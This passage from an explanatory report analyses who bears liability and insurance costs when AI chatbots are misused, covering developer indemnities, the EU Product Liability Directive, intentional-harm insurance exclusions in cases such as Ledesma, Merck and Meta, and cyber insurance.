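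The $10m fraud example shows roughly how large these leftover costs have to be. If the deployer bears the whole loss and monitors its chatbot, the developer's $220,000 filter cuts the yearly chance of fraud from 6 to 3 per cent. With one such customer, the developer would install the filter only if each fraud left it with more than about $7.3m in costs that it could not pass on. If the same filter protected ten such customers, about $730,000 per fraud would be enough. With 1,000 customers, the threshold would be about $7,300, which a few days of an engineer's and an in-house lawyer's time could cost.

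So a customer indemnity doesn't remove the developer's incentive to provide a safeguard that protects everybody at once. It comes much closer to doing so for precautions the developer must pay for separately for each customer, such as having staff review suspicious conversations at one payments company. Those still cost $220,000 per customer in the example, and the $7.3m threshold doesn't fall as the developer grows. The developer will also spend too little on the shared filter. If it bears $500,000 of the cost of each fraud and the deployer bears the other $10m, the developer will spend only about a twentieth of what it would spend if it bore the full cost.

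The developer is also likely to get less publicity when a deployer stands between it and the public. Reporters covering the Raine case write about ChatGPT, which people associate with OpenAI. The retired teacher received a message in a furniture shop's name and may never find out whose model wrote it.

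## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, so it covers chatbots, while American courts are still deciding whether chatbots are products. The directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. The EU's 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass national laws that achieve what it requires.

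The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies first supply in the EU on or after December 9, 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which had left a one-day gap between the old rules and the new. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but AI products change often, and an updated chatbot generally counts as a new product if the update changes what it does and adds risks that its maker didn't foresee.

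### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under recital 13 of the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems are manufacturers. Recitals guide courts but, unlike the articles, do not bind them. The directive doesn't mention AI models separately, but under Article 4 a component can be any intangible item built into a product. A developer that supplies the model inside someone else's app is therefore probably a component manufacturer.

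Under Article 4, a manufacturer can be a company that develops a product or one that only puts its name on a product somebody else made, so a deployer that puts its own name on an AI product is a manufacturer too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, Januschewsky (2026) does not think that merely using AI at work makes someone a manufacturer, and gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT.

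Under Article 8(2), a company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. This could apply to a company that downloads a model, retrains it to answer medical questions and sells the result. It probably wouldn't apply to a company that customises a model through the developer's service, because modifications the developer authorises are within the developer's control. The modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product it did not modify.

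The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects rather than the volunteers who wrote it. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify, since its connection to the business probably matters more than its price.

### When an AI product is defective

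Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a ban on misuse in a chatbot's terms of use is unlikely to help its developer much. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour, such as an AI system, is liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

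Deliberate crime is harder to classify. Recital 46, which deals with proof, limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer would cite this if a poisoner had used its chatbot to choose a poison. The victim's family would cite Article 13, under which a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, and the family would argue that a jailbreak is similar. They would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, which would be easiest if the developer knew about the jailbreak and had not fixed it.

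### An injured neighbour

Suppose a Munich company sells a household-advice app built on an American developer's model. The developer's filter is meant to block instructions for mixing dangerous chemicals. A tenant with a blocked drain ignores the app's rule against such questions and keeps asking for something stronger. The filter misses one question, and the tenant follows the app's answer. Toxic gas drifts into the next flat and damages a bus driver's lungs. Her treatment and lost earnings come to €500,000, and the court adds €100,000 for pain and suffering, which national law allows.

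The driver can claim the whole €600,000 from the app company, the developer or both together, but she cannot collect it twice. Article 12 calls this joint and several liability. If the developer is based outside the EU, she can also claim from the business that imported its product or from its authorised representative in the EU. The tenant's foolishness doesn't reduce her claim, though it could have reduced his own if he had been injured, because Article 13 lets courts take account of the injured person's fault.

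She has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Once she presents a plausible case, Article 9 lets the court order the defendants to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results for the filter. If a defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendants can try to rebut the presumption. The disclosure rule gives her a good reason to sue the developer as well, since the app company may not have the filter's test results.

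The developer has several possible defences:

- It could argue that her injury came from information, which recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. She would reply that her complaint is about a filter that didn't work. Courts have yet to decide where that line falls for chatbots.
- It could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the weakness, given the most advanced knowledge available. That will fail if researchers had already published the trick. A developer that can still update its model also has to answer for weaknesses that emerge after launch.
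- Under Article 11(1)(f), it could show that the defect came from the app's design or from the app company's instructions. If the app company had switched the filter off, this would probably succeed.

That last defence resembles the conditional indemnity in the $10m example. A deployer that leaves a safeguard on shares liability with the developer, but one that turns it off may be solely liable to the victim.

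### What the contract can still do

Article 15 prevents companies from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. The driver can therefore ignore any cap or indemnity in the agreement between the app company and the developer. National laws may not cap her claim either. Germany previously capped manufacturers' liability at €85m, but its reform was to remove that limit, according to osna.fm's *Germany to Tighten Product Liability Laws*.

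The contract still matters a great deal between the two companies. Article 14 allows whichever of them pays the driver to seek repayment from the other, known as recourse, under national law. The table shows a case in which a court would assign two-thirds of the blame to the developer and one-third to the app company. It excludes legal fees, and the driver receives €600,000 in every row.

| Contract, and whom the driver sues | App company bears | Developer bears |
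|---|---|---|
| Nothing agreed about recourse; either company | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Developer's liability capped at €60,000; app company | €540,000 | €60,000 |
| Waiver of recourse against a small developer; app company | €600,000 | €0 |
| Waiver of recourse against a small developer; developer | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| App company indemnifies developer; either company | €600,000 | €0 |
| As above, but the app company has only €100,000; developer | €100,000 | €500,000 |

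Article 12(2) lets a company that builds another firm's software into its product waive its right of recourse against that firm, provided the firm is a micro or small enterprise. The firm must have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10m in turnover or assets, counting the companies linked to it. The waiver protects the software developer only if the injured person sues the company that built in the software. If the injured person sues the developer, the developer has to pay and can recover only the other company's share. An indemnity from that company protects the developer in both cases.

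OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too large to use Article 12(2), the directive's special rule for small firms. Nothing in the directive forbids a large developer from asking for an indemnity, and the articles leave recourse to national law. A deployer could argue that legislators would not have needed the special rule if large firms could already make their customers bear the loss, but the developers' position seems stronger. National courts may still strike out an unfair standard term. A European customer of Anthropic can't rely on California's rule about active negligence, because California law doesn't govern its contract.

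The last row differs most from the travel company's case, in which the tour operator recovered only $2.6m of its $5m. The driver recovers the full amount because each company owes her all of it, so the developer bears the risk that the app company cannot pay. This is close to the residual liability that Hay and Spier recommend for insolvent customers. But when the app company can pay, the indemnity still removes most of the developer's financial reason to improve the filter.

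### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals, or insurers and heirs who take over their rights, can claim. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless it is used only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. A family could claim the cost of recovering photographs that a faulty AI assistant deleted, but a photographer could not claim for lost client files.

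Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss (money lost without any injury or damage to property), discrimination and breaches of privacy. The retired teacher could not recover the $30,000 she sent to the fraudster. If the fraud caused her a medically recognised depression and she could prove that a defect was responsible, she could claim for treatment and lost income, but not for her savings. The tour operator that wired $5m to the wrong account would have no claim, both because it is a company and because its loss was purely financial. The applicants suing Workday for discrimination would also have no claim. If criminals used an AI system to shut down a hospital, injured patients might have a claim against the system's maker, but the hospital could not recover its lost revenue.

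These limits reflect the directive's purpose of protecting physical safety, and according to recital 22, professional data is excluded to avoid excessive litigation. Because of these limits, a developer's biggest exposure to fraud remains under national law. Victims can still sue for negligence or breach of contract, but they usually have to prove fault, and a contract can limit what a business customer recovers.

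### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. It covered more than physical injury, so it might have helped the teacher. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

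The argument resumed in the European Parliament in October 2026. Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, and the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly lets regulators fine companies, and those fines don't compensate victims of fraud.

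Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. This would fill a gap, because a manufacturer is not liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The developer of an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test has arguably done neither. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said that several members of parliament see such incidents as evidence of gaps that leave the public and European businesses exposed (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

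### National laws in December 2026

Many countries will miss the December 9 deadline. A summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27, Januschewsky reports. Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4.

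Until a country writes the directive into its national law, an injured person there generally cannot enforce it directly against a company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. Januschewsky advises Austrian software makers to act as though the new rules already applied.

The finished national laws will also differ a little. Finland plans to keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have drafted easier tests for claimants who struggle with technical proof, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits them.

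### Industry's objections and the replies

German business groups contested details of their country's law. In written evidence printed in the Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (2026), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) warned of higher prices and extra paperwork. It worried that records of failed tests could count against a company that hadn't also documented its fixes, and that a competitor might secretly fund a lawsuit to obtain trade secrets. The Federation of German Industries, in an entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), asked courts to interpret the new rules narrowly.

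Consumer advocates answered that the old law left people with no one to sue. At the hearing recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2026), Gabriele Bernhardt of the consumer advice centre in Baden-Württemberg said that buyers often can't find a foreign manufacturer's name or address and have to bear the loss themselves. Bernhardt welcomed making manufacturers' EU representatives liable, but wanted manufacturers to give them enough money to pay claims.

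Rupert Bellinghausen, a lawyer who has defended companies in product cases for 30 years, saw no reason why AI should carry less liability than hardware, and thought claimants needed help with proof because they can't look inside an AI system. But he warned that the presumptions could push companies into settling weak claims, as happens in the United States. Article 9 partly addresses the worry about trade secrets by limiting disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and letting courts protect confidential material. DIHK wanted judges to be able to examine trade secrets without showing them to the opposing party.

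DIHK's strongest objection concerns small companies that build on foreign software. DIHK argued that consumers will sue the German company first and leave it to pursue a supplier abroad, perhaps in the United States, where courts have mostly refused to apply product liability to software. A deployer of an American AI model can be in a worse position, because its contract may require it to indemnify the supplier it would be pursuing.

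DIHK asked for an express rule allowing waivers of recourse, but such a rule would not help that deployer. The German government thought the rule unnecessary because companies can already agree to such waivers. DIHK replied that courts might strike them out of standard terms, and it wanted certainty for small software makers. But if a waiver protects a small software maker, the company that bought its software, which may be just as small, has to pay the whole claim.

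## Insurance exclusions for deliberate harm

A company that has to pay a whole claim and can't recover anything from its software supplier will probably turn to its insurer. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to people it has hurt and the cost of defending their lawsuits. Insurers won't pay for harm the policyholder intended, but they find it harder to refuse when the policyholder was only careless and someone else intended the harm. The furniture shop is in that position when a stranger uses its chatbot to defraud the retired teacher.

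### Why insurers don't pay for intended harm

Insurance depends on chance. An insurer that covers 10,000 shops can't tell which will have a customer slip on a wet floor, but it can estimate how many will and charge each shop accordingly. Such estimates are no use for harm that a policyholder can cause at will. Moral hazard is also greatest when the harm is deliberate. If a payments company could insure itself against claims from people it had defrauded, it could keep their money, leave the insurer to repay them, and let honest policyholders bear the cost through their premiums.

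Public policy also supports excluding deliberate harm, since few legislators want companies to be able to insure themselves against the consequences of their own crimes. In California, section 533 of the Insurance Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code*, frees an insurer from paying for a loss caused by the insured's "wilful act", but not for one caused by the negligence of the insured, its agents or others. In *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia*, the California Supreme Court treated section 533 as an "implied exclusionary clause" in every insurance policy, so it applies even where the policy doesn't mention deliberate harm.

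Most policies mention deliberate harm. The commercial general liability policy, the basic liability cover that American businesses buy, pays for bodily injury and property damage only if they were caused by an "occurrence", defined as an accident. It also excludes injury that was "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". The homeowner's policy in *J. C. Penney Casualty Ins. Co. v. M. K.* (1991) used the same words. A man had molested a child, and his insurer sued him, the child and her mother to establish that it owed nothing. The child and her mother sided with the abuser on coverage because they needed his policy to pay them. The California Supreme Court treated the abuse as a wilful act, which section 533 of the California Insurance Code bars insurers from covering.

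The words "from the standpoint of the insured" mean that a stranger's intention doesn't count. But "expected" covers more than "intended". If the furniture shop knew that its chatbot was producing scam messages every week and left it running, an insurer could argue that the shop expected the next one.

Section 533 can also bar cover for claims that don't require proof of intent. A company sued a talent agency for deliberately interfering with its contracts and added claims of this kind. A federal court held in 2023 that the agency had no cover for the added claims either, because they were inseparable from the deliberate conduct, as Hasan explains in *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage*. A deployer that faces fraud and negligence claims over the same events could lose cover for both.

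### A contractor, its employee and a pupil

The leading California case on harm intended by someone other than the insured is *Liberty Surplus Ins. Corp. v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Co., Inc.* (2018). Ledesma & Meyer managed a construction project at a middle school in San Bernardino and assigned Darold Hecht to it as an assistant superintendent. In 2010 a 13-year-old student sued, alleging that Hecht had sexually abused her and that the company had been negligent in hiring, retaining and supervising him.

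The company's insurer, Liberty, paid for lawyers but reserved the right to refuse cover later. It then asked a federal court to declare that it owed the company nothing. The trial judge agreed, finding that hiring Hecht was too remote from the abuse to count as its cause, and that hiring somebody is a deliberate act, which doesn't become an accident because the employer wanted no one to get hurt. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether a suit over negligent hiring can allege an accident when the employee injured the victim on purpose.

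The court held that it can. It began by separating the two wrongs. Everyone accepted that Hecht's abuse was wilful and uninsurable, but the pupil was suing the company for its own negligence. The court had made the same distinction in 2010, in a case about a Little League coach who abused a boy in the home of the coach's mother. The policy's exclusion for intentional acts applied to the coach but did not remove cover for his mother's failure to stop him.

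The court applied the ordinary causation rule for injury claims, under which the company's negligence must have been a substantial factor in the harm. A jury could find that it was. The court saw no reason why a causal link strong enough to make the company liable would be too weak for insurance coverage.

Although hiring is deliberate, as the trial judge pointed out, California courts accept that a deliberate act can lead to an accident if an additional, unexpected, independent and unforeseen event then causes the damage. From the company's point of view, Hecht's abuse of a child could be such an event.

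Liberty's position would have left employers without cover for negligent supervision whenever an employee acted deliberately. The court acknowledged that society wants employers to take precautions, but thought the threat of liability significantly deters even insured employers. It also saw no overriding policy reason to deny an abused person money from insurance "purchased by the negligent facilitator". The court cited no evidence about how insured employers behave, so its view of deterrence is a judgment. Economists would want to know whether the insurer checks how the employer supervises its staff.

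The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup calls *Ledesma* the most important of several California cases that treat negligent hiring as itself an occurrence. The reasoning in *Ledesma* applies fairly well to AI. Suppose a man asks a garden centre's chatbot which products give off toxic gas when mixed, and uses the answer to injure a neighbour. The neighbour sues the garden centre because nobody there had tested the chatbot with dangerous questions. Although the man intended the harm, the attack could be an accident from the garden centre's standpoint, so its general liability insurer would probably have to defend it.

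The same policy would do little for the retired teacher, because she lost money and suffered no bodily injury or property damage. In 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for a similar reason that the insurer Chubb did not have to defend the pharmacy chain Rite Aid against Ohio counties seeking to recover their spending on the opioid epidemic. The counties sought only economic losses. A deployer worried about fraud needs other cover, such as professional liability insurance.

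The neighbour must show that the garden centre should have foreseen such an attack, but the insurer doesn't have to pay if the garden centre expected one. The neighbour can succeed on both points because a company may fail to expect what it should have foreseen. The coach's mother allegedly had "reason to believe" that abuse was taking place in her home, and the exclusion still didn't remove her cover. But as warnings accumulate, it becomes harder for a company to deny that it expected an attack, so a developer that has logged the same trick thousands of times is in a weaker position than a garden centre that has never heard of it.

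### Policies that exclude the whole event

The California Supreme Court limited its ruling to policies without "an applicable exclusion", and insurers can add one. In an older federal case that the trial judge had cited, a taxi company sought cover after one of its drivers molested a child at a school. The California Supreme Court thought that case differed from Ledesma & Meyer's partly because the taxi company's policy expressly excluded damages arising from assault.

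Insurers often put assault exclusions in the policies of bars and nightclubs. If one customer stabs another, the bar has no cover for the injury, whether or not its door staff were careless. An "expected or intended" exclusion depends on the insured's state of mind, while an "arising out of" exclusion like this one depends only on how the injury arose.

Courts generally enforce a broad exclusion if its wording is clear. In 2022 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a supplier was not covered because its policy excluded claims "in any way connected with" its activities in certain New York counties. A Home Depot worker in one of those counties had been hurt by a blind-cutting machine that the supplier provided and maintained.

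AI contracts contain both types of exclusion. The table compares insurance wordings with the indemnities of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. For OpenAI and Microsoft, the deliberate harm is copyright infringement by an end user.

| Protection and its exclusion | Whose conduct removes the protection | Can a careless company stay protected if someone else meant the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability policy, section 533 | The insured's | Yes |
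| Liability policy, "expected or intended" | The insured's | Yes, unless it expected the harm |
| Liability policy, "arising out of" assault | Anyone's | No |
| OpenAI's output indemnity to customers | The customer's or an end user's | No |
| Microsoft's copyright commitment to customers | The customer's | Only if it kept to the required safeguards |
| Anthropic's right to indemnity from customers | Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach | Probably |

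The last row is closest to section 533, because only Anthropic's own conduct counts and carelessness probably isn't enough. A deployer relying on OpenAI's indemnity is more like the nightclub, since it can lose protection because of something a stranger knew and it didn't.

### Merck and the NotPetya attack

An exclusion can also depend on who the attacker is. On June 27, 2017, malware known as NotPetya began locking up computers around the world. The attackers had broken into the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government, and hidden the malware in its updates. The American drugmaker Merck ran the program on a server in Ukraine. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000, disrupting its manufacturing, research and sales. Merck put the damage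 at about $1.4bn, according to Carrier Management.

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover every cause of loss they don't exclude. Together they provided up to $1.75bn above a $150m deductible and expressly covered corrupted data and software. But they excluded loss caused by "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents, in peace or war. In August 2018, most of the insurers refused to pay, after their consultant, Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely responsible.

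Merck won in the New Jersey trial court on December 6, 2021. The judge found that insurers had used virtually the same wording for many years, knew that cyberattacks were becoming more common, and could have rewritten the clause but didn't. He concluded that Merck was therefore entitled to read it as applying only to traditional warfare.

In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the eight remaining insurers disputed about $699m. They argued that "hostile" means showing ill will, so any government act meant to harm somebody fell under the exclusion for hostile action. The appeal court ruled on May 1 that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers, whoever was behind it.

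The court relied on the general rule that an insurer must prove an exclusion applies, and that courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. A deployer that loses an indemnity under a vague misuse exclusion can't count on the same protection. Microsoft's copyright commitment requires the customer to prove that it met the requirements, and Anthropic's contract requires the arbitrator to treat neither side as the drafter.

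Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before New Jersey's highest court could hear their appeal, and the terms were not disclosed. The food company Mondelez sued its insurer Zurich in Illinois in 2018 over NotPetya losses of about $100m, after Zurich relied on a similar exclusion. That case also settled on undisclosed terms, in 2022, without a ruling on the exclusion.

### Proving who attacked and why

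Neither New Jersey court decided whether Russia was responsible. The parties disputed this, but the judges read the exclusion narrowly and so didn't need to resolve the question. If the insurers had written a clearer clause, they would have had to prove that Russia was responsible.

Proving that Russia launched the NotPetya attack would have been expensive for Merck's insurers. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, but a public statement doesn't give insurers the intelligence behind it. The motive was also unclear. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, and some victims paid, so it looked like ordinary crime. It spread to at least 64 countries and hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (K&L Gates, 2023) describes the damage to Merck and other American companies as collateral,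 so even if Russia launched the attack, it may not have meant to hurt Merck.

Insurers can lose disputes over war exclusions even when it is clear who caused the damage. Two armed men hijacked a Pan Am aircraft, and an explosion destroyed it after the passengers had left. A federal appeals court held that the insurers had not shown that their war exclusion applied to the loss. In 2019 another appeals court refused to apply a war exclusion to losses from rockets that Hamas fired from Gaza, because Hamas was not acting as a government at the time.

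Insurers responded to NotPetya by rewriting the clauses. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist insurers, told its members to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The requirement applies to stand-alone cyber policies that began or renewed from March 31, 2023. Policies must also state whether they cover the computers of a company outside the affected state, the issue Merck faced, and how the parties will attribute an attack. Customers can therefore see these terms in advance, but attribution still depends on evidence that neither side may have.

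An exclusion for deliberate misuse of AI raises the same difficulties on a smaller scale. A request for a refund notice might come from a fraudster, a new employee learning the job or a researcher testing the chatbot. In the teacher's case, the fraudster has disappeared. The developer and the deployer may have logs, but these record what people typed, not what they intended. A clause about precautions, such as leaving a filter on, avoids this problem because nobody has to prove a motive.

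### Meta's insurers and deliberate design

A dispute between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and its insurers involves the same principles, applied to a software product. Lawsuits allege that Meta designed its platforms to be addictive and so caused depression, self-harm and other injuries among children. About 3,400 come from individuals and 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and 43 states have also sued. Meta asked its general liability insurers to pay for its lawyers, but Hartford and Chubb asked a Delaware court to rule that they didn't have to, and several other insurers joined them.

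Judge Sheldon Rennie ruled for the insurers on February 27, 2026, in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026). California law governed the policies, and under that law a customer only has to show that a claim might be covered, while the insurer has to show that it can't be.

Rennie first asked whether the complaints alleged anything other than strictly deliberate conduct. Many accused Meta of negligence, but he considered the alleged facts rather than the label, and found that every allegation concerned a business decision to increase the time people spent on the platforms. It didn't matter whether Meta wanted anyone to be hurt. In a case about tree trimming, a slip of the chainsaw might have been an accident, but a decision to cut trees on what turns out to be a neighbour's land is not. Rennie found nothing like a chainsaw slip in the complaints against Meta.

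Meta argued that it did not produce the harmful posts. It relied on *Ledesma* and compared the people who wrote the posts to Hecht, whose abuse was independent and unforeseen from his employer's point of view. Rennie preferred comparisons to McKesson, a drug distributor, and SureFire, a maker of gun accessories. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2024 that McKesson could not treat the conduct of doctors, pharmacists and users as unforeseen, because opioid addiction was the "functionally inevitable" result of how it distributed its drugs. A federal court had reasoned similarly about SureFire after a mass shooting that the victims linked to its advertising, though that decision was under appeal. Meta had allegedly built its platforms to deliver other people's posts to children, so the posts were part of the design.

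That distinction is persuasive, since a construction company gains nothing from an employee's abuse of a child, while Meta's business depends on people posting and viewing content. But the ruling goes further than it needed to. Rennie wrote that under current California law an accident can't arise merely from unintended harm. Yet in *Ledesma*, the court accepted that hiring Hecht was deliberate and still found that the result could be an accident. Justice Goodwin Liu, who agreed with the outcome in a separate opinion, wrote more plainly that the accident is the unexpected consequence, not the conduct that led to it. The majority discussed an older case in which a supplier of aluminium doors was covered when the doors unexpectedly failed after installation, although it had sold them deliberately.

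The critics quoted in the trade press mostly represent policyholders. Tae Andrews, a lawyer not involved in the case, told Insurance Journal that Delaware courts were "hollowing out" the duty to defend (*Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation*, 2026). Malone and O'Neill called the ruling "potentially troubling" in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* (2026). The insurers can answer that Meta wanted them to pay to defend thousands of suits over the central feature of its business.

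In March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in the first individual trial to reach a verdict against it, and held Meta and YouTube liable for millions of dollars, as Salimbene and Fliegel (2026) report in *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling*. Meta then argued in the insurance case that a negligence verdict showed its conduct could have been accidental. Rennie rejected this argument in his May *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), because a company can be negligent without having an "accident" in the insurance sense. He also entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal, and on June 11 Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court to review the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

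The ruling decides only who pays for Meta's defence. It formally leaves open whether the insurers must pay any damages, although Meta will struggle to win that point if the conduct wasn't an accident. Another court may rule differently. Google won a bid to have a California court hear its own dispute over cover for social media claims, Law360 reported in *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* on October 1.

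*Meta's insurers already won't defend it* (Recamara, 2026) describes a trial starting in August in which 30 states sought more than $1 trillion, enough to matter even to Meta. Recamara explains that plaintiffs allege deliberate design because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but generally not for how the platform itself works. So the allegation that gets a lawsuit past Section 230 can leave the defendant without insurance, and a plaintiff suing a smaller company might win a judgment that nobody can pay.

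### What the Meta ruling could mean for AI developers

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026), calls the Meta decision an "early skirmish" and expects disputes over AI products to follow. The Raine family's allegations fit easily into Rennie's first step. The family alleges that OpenAI had technology that could block conversations and chose not to use it for self-harm, a choice an insurer would call deliberate. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October present a further difficulty. An article about the Meta case posted by the law firm Perkins Coie quotes a warning that government suits seek civil penalties and other relief that may not count as "damages", the only thing liability policies promise to pay.

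A fraud filter that a developer built, tested and sold, but that failed against a new trick, looks more like the aluminium doors, while a developer that decided to release its model without a filter looks more like Meta. That distinction would give developers a good reason to build filters, but Rennie's second step could undermine it. He cited a case in which a contractor laid carpet tiles over a floor it knew gave off moisture. The contractor had underestimated the risk, but the court held that the damage was not an accident, because the risk was known.

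Most AI developers test their models before release and record the weaknesses they find. A developer that found a jailbreak, judged it minor and released the model anyway would be in the contractor's position, while one that never tested could say it did not expect the harm. If courts applied the rule this way, insurance would favour developers that test less, and the records of a careful test would become the insurer's best evidence for denying a claim. An insurer could avoid the problem by requiring tests and agreeing not to treat their results as proof that the developer expected the harm.

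A developer without insurance has more reason to want indemnities from its customers. The deployer may then have to pay for harm caused by a design decision that the developer's own insurer refused to cover.

### Whether the exclusions are worth it

The case for excluding the insured's own deliberate harm is strong. Without the exclusion, honest customers would pay for dishonest ones and fraud would become more profitable. But the exclusion prevents victims from collecting from the wrongdoer's insurer, and the wrongdoer may have no money. California bars coverage for the abuser but, as *Ledesma* shows, not for the careless employer.

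Insurers also defend wider exclusions as a way to keep cover affordable, but this argument is weaker. Suppose a small deployer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1m claim from its own mistakes and a 2 per cent chance of a $1m claim because strangers misuse its chatbot. Ignoring the insurer's overheads, cover for both costs $30,000 a year. Excluding misuse lowers the price to $10,000, but only because the other $20,000 of expected loss falls on the deployer or the victims.

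The exclusion reduces harm only if it makes the deployer more careful. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of misuse that causes a $1m loss, and monitoring would halve that chance for $3,000 a year. A deployer with $1m to lose would monitor, because doing so would save it an expected $10,000 a year. A deployer with only $200,000 to lose would save an expected $2,000, so it wouldn't monitor, and a victim could recover at most a fifth of the loss from it.

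If the insurer instead covered misuse on condition that the deployer monitored, the small deployer would face a 2 per cent chance of losing its whole $200,000 if it did not monitor. That expected loss of $4,000 is more than monitoring costs, so the deployer would monitor, the chance of misuse would fall to 1 per cent, and victims would receive the full $1m. The policy would cost $20,000 a year, and a company with so little to lose might not buy it unless a law or a large customer required it. But a misuse exclusion with no condition attached would still be worse for everyone except the insurer.

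The best argument for excluding harm by strangers concerns the size and unpredictability of the losses more than anyone's carelessness. A New Jersey court explained in 1992 that war exclusions exist because insurers can't evaluate the risk. Insurers base premiums on past experience, and one war can produce more claims than decades of ordinary business. NotPetya reached 64 countries through a single accounting program, and a jailbreak that works on a widely used model could produce claims against many deployers at once. An insurer that had promised to pay all of those claims might fail and leave them all unpaid.

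That justifies limiting cover for very large, simultaneous losses, but not refusing cover for a single fraud against a retired teacher. Lloyd's asked for roughly such a limit when it singled out attacks that impair a whole state.

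## Ransomware and what cyber insurers demanded

An insurer can cover harm by strangers, rather than exclude it, and require its customers to take precautions. Cyber insurers have done this with ransomware since about 2021. In a ransomware attack, criminals break into an organisation's computers, encrypt the files and demand money to unlock them. Many also steal data and threaten to publish it. A typical cyber policy pays for the ransom, the experts who handle the attack, the income lost while systems are down, and claims from outsiders harmed by the attack. Covering outsiders' claims makes cyber insurance fairly similar to an AI indemnity, because in both cases a stranger does the deliberate harm and a company that may have been careless is held liable for it.

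### Cheap cover, then heavy losses

Insurers began selling cyber policies in the 1990s, mostly to American companies worried about their liability for lost personal data. Some early underwriters studied an applicant's security closely before offering a price, but they stopped as new insurers entered the market, because customers could buy from a rival that asked fewer questions. MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) studied cyber insurance for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Their report, *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, quotes an underwriter who remembered applicants with terrible security answering no to every question and still getting a policy.

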